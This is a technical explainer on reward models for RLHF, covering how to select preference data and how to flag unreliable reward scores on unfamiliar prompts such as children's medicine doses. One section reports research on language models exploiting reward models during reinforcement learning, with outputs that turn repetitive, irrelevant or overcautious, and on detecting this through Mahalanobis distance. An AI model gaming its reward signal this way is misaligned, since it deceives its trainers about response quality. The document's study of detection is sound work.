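The developer can also ask annotators to pick the best response from a larger set. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends this when human labels are scarce, and recommends collecting more comparisons from smaller sets when labels are cheap. It states that finding the best of N responses takes at most $\log_2 N$ pairwise comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A tournament with eight responses has three rounds and seven comparisons, so larger sets take more extra effort than the paper suggests.

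Choosing which comparisons to label can improve a reward model without adding labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its selection rule beat five others at three labeling budgets, measured by best-of-8 on 1,000 held-out prompts. Other reward models graded the results, which is weaker evidence than human judgments. *Reviving The Classics* found that comparing responses to different prompts usually improved accuracy for a given number of labels, though its labels came from reward models rather than people.

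Adding more comparisons may, by itself, improve accuracy very little. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to a small starting set hardly improved the reward model. After filtering and correction guided by human labels, 290,000 comparisons were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion, on benchmarks. Land and Bikel's audit gives some reason to distrust the Skywork models' benchmark scores. The paper also estimates that each human-labeled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, 1,000 comparisons on dose questions would cost $100 to $700, although pharmacists would charge more.

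| Choice | Novelty it helps with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head instead of implicit reward | Response shift, mainly new wording | Strong for new wording; the result reversed on mathematics and code |
| Text-generation penalty | Prompt and response shift | Mixed; gains depend on the model |
| Batch sum-to-zero penalty | Response shift, especially misleading style | Moderate; no overall gain on RM-Bench |
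| Joint training on attribute ratings | Prompt and response shift; may make a criterion change easier to learn from a few labels | Moderate for general accuracy; untested for criterion change |
| Generative model instead of scalar head | Prompt and response shift | Fairly strong; matched data at two sizes, but one study |
| Unlabeled responses from the new subject | Prompt and response shift | One experiment, on summaries |
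| Written criteria | Criterion change, if the criteria are right | Weak; little matched evidence |
| More prompts instead of more responses per prompt | Prompt shift | Moderate; one direct test, in mathematics |
| Responses from several language models | Response shift | Indirect; accuracy falls with unfamiliar writers |

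## Flagging unreliable scores when there are no human labels

Only human judgments on the new prompts can show whether people's criteria have changed. A developer who has none yet can still use warning signals calculated from the reward model and the text to decide which scores to check.

### Judging a flag

Suppose a reward model ranks 750 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and a signal flags 200 of the pairs as doubtful. The model is right on 110 of the flagged pairs (55%) and 640 of the other 800 (80%). Flagging 200 pairs at random would have left accuracy on the unflagged pairs at 75%, and flagging only errors would have raised it to 94%. The signal catches 90 of the 250 errors and leaves 160 unflagged.

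The result depends on how many pairs the developer flags, so it's better to look at every possible threshold. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the two quantities needed. If $c_j$ is the model's confidence on pair $j$, the share scored at threshold $\tau$ is the share of pairs with $c_j\ge\tau$, and the error rate among them is

$$\frac{\sum_j \mathbf 1[c_j\ge\tau]\,\mathbf 1[\text{pair } j \text{ ranked wrongly}]}{\sum_j \mathbf 1[c_j\ge\tau]}.$$

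When accuracy is plotted against the share of pairs scored, a useful signal makes accuracy rise as the developer scores fewer pairs, while a useless one leaves it flat. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) plots error instead and summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. A more accurate model has a smaller area even if its signal is useless, so comparing signals by area is fair only on the same model.

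Any new signal should also flag unreliable scores better than the reward gap, which is already available from the scores. Dropping pairs with small gaps raises measured accuracy even for a perfect reward model. If half the pairs split people 90–10 and the other half 60–40, a perfect model scores 75% on all of them and 90% after dropping the close calls. But people like the two responses in a close call almost equally, so mistakes there do little harm, and the developer mainly needs to find mistakes where the reward gap is large.

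### Distance from the training data

One signal measures how unusual a response's hidden state $h$ is compared with those in the training data. If the training hidden states have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

Mahalanobis distance, unlike ordinary distance, accounts for how features vary together. Suppose detail and caution each average 2 in how-to responses, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, because detailed answers tend to have few warnings. A response with detail 3 and caution 1 is as far from the mean in ordinary distance as one with detail 3 and caution 3, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.1 and 3.2. If the features follow a normal distribution, 57% of training responses are at least as unusual as the first response and only 0.7% are at least as unusual as the second, so a 1%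 threshold would flag only the second.

On a dose question, the developer needs nearly the opposite. A detailed, cautious answer may be the best one available, while the ibuprofen response, with detail 3 and caution 1, passes without a warning.

A single mean also summarizes varied data crudely. The standard version for classifiers, which *ReMaD* (2026) describes, gives each class its own mean, uses one covariance for all classes, and measures the distance to the nearest mean. A reward model has no classes, but kinds of prompt could be used instead. Another option is to measure the distance to the nearest training examples, which is slow when the training set is large.

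If the hidden state encodes the subject, dose questions may all be far from the training data, but so may questions about pruning roses, where the how-to weights might work well. Distance can indicate that text is unfamiliar, as with the table of doses by body weight, but not whether its score is wrong.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained from different random starting weights or on different samples of the comparisons. The average of their scores is used as the final score, and the standard deviation measures uncertainty. The models should agree where the comparisons determine the score and differ where it depends on the starting weights or the sample.

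Training many full models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tests methods that need less. One puts 20 small scoring networks on top of a single frozen language model. Another trains eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added throughout the network. A third scores each response 20 times using dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero.

The prompt offset can ruin this signal. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that reward models can disagree about a score simply because each has a different offset. The table shows three models' scores for the detailed and cautious ibuprofen responses.

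| Model | Detailed response | Cautious response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | −1.2 | −1.9 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Because each model can add its own offset to its scores, the models can score the same response very differently even when they produce nearly the same gap between two responses. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. Taking the standard deviation of the gap across models removes the offsets exactly. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measures how much the scores of single responses vary across ten reward models built on the same language model. Unless the offsets are constrained, that variance may be of little use for judging which response is better.

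*RewardUQ* trained its models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, so most of the test prompts came from new sources. It compared the three ensembles with a Bayesian final layer, which did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it was already a Skywork reward model, though Land and Bikel's doubts about the Skywork models' benchmark scores apply to this result too. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

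### Uncertainty in the final layer

A Bayesian final layer replaces each weight in the scalar head with a range of plausible values. For a linear head, this gives the standard error from the coverage check, with the penalty included. One weakness is that a linear head can give a narrow range of scores even for extreme feature values. If the how-to comparisons estimate the weight on detail to within 0.064, the head will give a fairly narrow range for the value of ten extra points of detail, even though no training response came close to that much.

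Xu and colleagues use a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Their model reads both responses together and predicts the gap directly, so the offset never arises. It passes the hidden state through a large set of fixed random waves, $\phi(h)$, and fits weights to those. If $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of the weights and $\lambda$ a scaling factor, the uncertainty is

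$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi(h)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(h)},$$

and the model divides its predicted gap by $u$. With $u=1.4$, a gap of 1.2 shrinks to 0.86, and the predicted share falls from 77% to 70%. The ranking stays the same.

They trained this model on 6,766 comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference and tested it on two benchmarks whose prompts came from other sources. Uncertainty was higher on the benchmarks than on the training data, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. They then sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model, DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

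| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The judge alone scored 92.3% on RewardBench, 5 points above the reward model. On the 9.2% of pairs with the highest uncertainty, it led by roughly 21 points. The uncertainty signal therefore finds pairs where the reward model is weak. This is some of the better evidence that flagging can work on new prompts. Much of the gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code, where the judge is far stronger.

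Safety is a worrying exception. When 42.5% of RewardBench pairs went to the judge, accuracy on the safety pairs was 90.0% if the judged pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 91.6% if they were chosen at random. Some of that difference may be chance, and choosing by uncertainty did slightly better on RM-Bench's safety section. But the RewardBench result suggests that the reward model was confident in some of its safety mistakes, and a dose question is more like those safety pairs than like a coding problem.

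### Models that output a distribution

Some reward models predict a whole distribution of rewards for each response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the distributions for two responses, the chance that the first is better is

$$P=\sum_{s}p_1(s)\sum_{t<s}p_2(t).$$

Suppose half of people would rate one response about a dose 2 out of 9 and the other half 8, while everyone would rate another response 5. Both responses average 5 and $P$ is 50%, but a single score for each can't show that people disagree only about the first.

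*Diffusion Reward Models* drops the fixed scale and generates 32 possible rewards for each response, starting from random noise, so the distribution can have several peaks, as human ratings often do. In HelpSteer2 data with repeated ratings, 28% of responses had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters. The model produced separate peaks for 63% of responses that people rated both low and high, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point.

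To flag a pair, the method estimates the chance $p$ that one response's reward exceeds the other's and calculates the uncertainty as $1-|2p-1|$, which is 1 when either response is equally likely to have the higher reward and 0 when the choice is certain. For best-of-N, it uses the chance that the runner-up is better than the winner. The table shows accuracy as the developer drops the most uncertain cases, on benchmarks that cover general requests (RMB), mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and code (MBPP+).

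| Test | All scored | 90% scored | 80% scored | 70% scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB, helpfulness pairs | 80.8% | 83.6% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 74.0% | 76.3% | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| MATH, best response | 50.8% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, best response | 60.9% | 62.3% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| MBPP+, best response | 69.4% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 70.4% |

The model dropped 30% of the helpfulness pairs. It was right on about 64% of those, compared with 88% of the pairs it kept. On code, it was right on about 67% of the dropped pairs and 70% of the kept ones, so the signal was nearly useless there.

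A wide distribution can mean that people disagree or that the model lacks data. More comparisons would help only if the model lacks data. If people disagree, sending the pair to one reviewer just adds one more opinion. A model trained on how-to ratings also learns how much people disagree about how-to answers, which may be a poor guide to how much they disagree about dose questions.

### Instability under rewording

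A developer can also reword the prompt several times, rescore the same responses, and measure how much the gap between their scores varies. If the preferred response changes when "How much ibuprofen can a six-year-old have?" becomes "What's the right ibuprofen dose for a child of six?", at least one of the rankings is wrong. The check needs no extra training, and it catches scores that depend on how the prompt happens to be worded.

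Stability is weak evidence that a score is right, because a scorer that ignored the prompt would also be perfectly stable. There is little direct evidence on how often unstable rankings are wrong, so stability is best used as a quick screen.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

The signals so far give a number with no fixed meaning. Conformal prediction turns such a number into an interval that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. It needs some labeled cases for calibration, and the how-to developer has these, but none on dose questions.

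Suppose people have rated 99 how-to responses that played no part in training. The developer computes the model's absolute prediction error on each and sorts the errors. For a 90% guarantee, the method takes the error ranked $\lceil 0.9\times(99+1)\rceil$, the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.2, the interval for a new response is its predicted rating plus or minus 1.2.

If the new response comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them, so it has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90. This guarantee holds even when the model is badly wrong, because a bad model gets a wide interval.

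The guarantee is an average over prompts, so the interval could cover 95% of ratings on four fifths of the prompts and 70% on the rest. An interval of fixed width also can't identify doubtful cases, because it is equally wide for every response. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, vary the width by training the reward model to predict many quantiles of the rating. The interval is wide where the quantiles are far apart. Calibration then determines how many neighbouring quantile ranges the interval must include.

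They tested the method on ratings from three datasets, measuring the error on the half of the responses with the least estimated uncertainty. On UltraFeedback, the average error was 0.46 rating points, compared with 0.51 for an ensemble, 0.72 for dropout, and 0.83 for a randomly chosen half. The method also had the lowest error on the other two datasets. Each test set came from the same dataset as the training data, though, so the results don't show how the methods perform on new kinds of prompt.

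Pan and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited calibration data, the interval has the right coverage for nearly every individual response. The proof assumes that the predicted quantiles become accurate and that ratings for a response have a single peak. The clusters in the HelpSteer2 ratings make the second assumption doubtful.

The interval's coverage depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Dose questions violate this assumption. Suppose errors on how-to ratings are normally distributed around zero, with 90% of them below 1.2 in size. If the model overrates dose responses by one point on average, with the same spread, the interval contains only 61% of the true ratings. The calculation would not reveal this drop. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts may affect their method's reliability.

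One variant gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new prompts. This can restore the guarantee if the calibration data contain enough such cases and people rate similar responses the same way on the calibration prompts and the new ones. It doesn't help if the calibration data contain nothing like a dose question, or if people judge responses to the new prompts by a different criterion.

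Ordinary comparisons don't reveal the true reward gap, so the method can only predict a set of choices containing the first response, the second, or both. When labelers agree only 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, a set with a 90% guarantee often has to contain both, which gives the developer no information.

### Responses altered by optimisation

Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards responses that exploit the reward model. A flag that catches these responses may still miss unreliable scores on new prompts, so evidence that it does the first should not count as evidence that it does the second.

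*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to detect when a language model is exploiting the reward model. The reward model, InfoRM, compresses its hidden state to keep mainly what helps predict preferences. The mean and covariance of this compressed state are computed from responses the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. The method flags a later response if its distance is larger than would be expected for 99% of those earlier responses, and tracks the share flagged during training. That share stayed low at first and rose sharply as exploitation began. GPT-4 identified exploiting responses by signs such as repetition, irrelevance and excessive caution. Across four language models, these responses had much larger distances than the others.

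The method compares responses with the same language model's earlier ones, so it can detect whether training has changed them but not whether the pairwise comparisons covered the prompt. If the language model had always given bare doses in milligrams, more bare doses would look normal.

The result also depends on InfoRM's compressed hidden state. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to exploitation, so a developer can't assume that the method will work on an existing reward model. Compression could also make a reward model more likely to lose a feature like caution, but it didn't visibly lower scores on ordinary benchmarks. With Llama 2, InfoRM scored 68.7% on RewardBench, compared with 64.9% for a standard reward model, and the two were about equal on familiar data.

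### Errors that leave no signal

The three models in the ensemble table score the detailed ibuprofen response about 0.6 higher than the other, which predicts that 65% of people would choose it. The models agree because they all learned the how-to weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.5 for caution. If people give caution a weight of 1.5 on dose questions, the true gap is −1.4 and only 20% would choose the detailed response.

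Better uncertainty estimates can't solve this. Two groups of parents could ask the same questions and receive the same responses, but one group weighs caution at 0.5 and the other at 1.5. If the training comparisons, the reward model and the new text are identical for both groups, every signal described here has the same value, even though the model is right for one group and badly wrong for the other. A large distance from the training data might prompt the developer to check, but it would do so for both groups.

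Such errors happen in practice. Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward models did far worse than chance on harmlessness because their scores reflected a definite preference that didn't apply there, rather than uncertainty.

Ensembles do help with some errors. According to Miao and colleagues, earlier work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues showed that ensembles reduce exploitation of the reward model in reinforcement learning, although Eisenstein and colleagues say in their title that ensembles "do not eliminate" it. Miao and colleagues ran their own test with Llama 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. Responses from the model trained with InfoRM beat those from the model trained with a standard reward model 58.5% of the time and lost 13.9%. Against an averaged ensemble, they won 49.2% and lost 15.3%, so the ensemble seems to have closed part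 of the gap between the standard reward model and InfoRM.

One way to address shared errors is to make the ensemble's members less alike. *RewardUQ* penalises each small network for moving far from its own random initial weights, which keeps the networks different. Pretraining the members separately would go further, since models with the same pretraining may represent a dose question in the same misleading way. But if every member learns only from how-to comparisons, none has evidence about how people judge medical answers. A member trained on other people's comparisons, or a judge like the one Xu and colleagues used, can add such evidence. Disagreement with the reward model is worth investigating, but agreement proves little if both make the same mistake.

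### Running a flag in practice

The developer should set the threshold using kinds of prompt left out of training, because a threshold set on familiar prompts will usually be too lenient for new ones. They can plot accuracy against the share of prompts scored for each left-out topic, then choose the threshold that reaches the target accuracy, say 80%, on the worst topic. If no threshold reaches the target, the signal isn't good enough for that kind of prompt.

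An alternative is to fix the share of pairs that the model must score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) favours this for ranking pairs because the penalty for leaving one unscored is hard to specify. Fixing the share also suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. But a fixed threshold can warn the team that new prompts are unusual. For example, it might flag 12% of how-to pairs and 45% of pairs from new prompts about doses. A rule that always flags 20% would hide that increase.

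Human reviewers then judge the flagged pairs. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that the share of cases a system passes on doesn't show whether the system is acceptable, because the outcome also depends on what happens to those cases. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the model was right on 80% of the 800 it kept. If reviewers are right on 75% of the other 200, the combined accuracy is 79%. If the flagged pairs are so close that reviewers are right on only 60%, it is 76%, just one point above the model's accuracy alone. For dose questions, the reviewers should include parents and pharmacists, since people who labeled the how-to data may apply the same criteria again.

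Best-of-N has to return a response even when every candidate's score is doubtful. *Diffusion Reward Models* subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average reward and picks the highest result. This improved best-of-N in every setting tested, but by less than 0.4 percentage points, so it doesn't replace review.

The developer should also send people a random sample of the unflagged pairs, which is the only way to find confident errors. Suppose tests on the left-out topics gave an estimate of 80% accuracy on unflagged pairs, but reviewers find the model right on only 96 of 150 unflagged dose pairs, or 64%. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the threshold doesn't work for dose questions. Some of the sample should be pairs in which one response is more detailed and the other more cautious, with those results reported separately. Even if reviewers find no dangerous mistakes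 in 150 random pairs, up to about 2% of unflagged pairs could still contain one.

Raising the threshold won't fix this kind of failure, because the model is confident about the pairs it gets wrong. The developer needs comparisons on dose questions to correct the weights, and should leave those choices to people until then.
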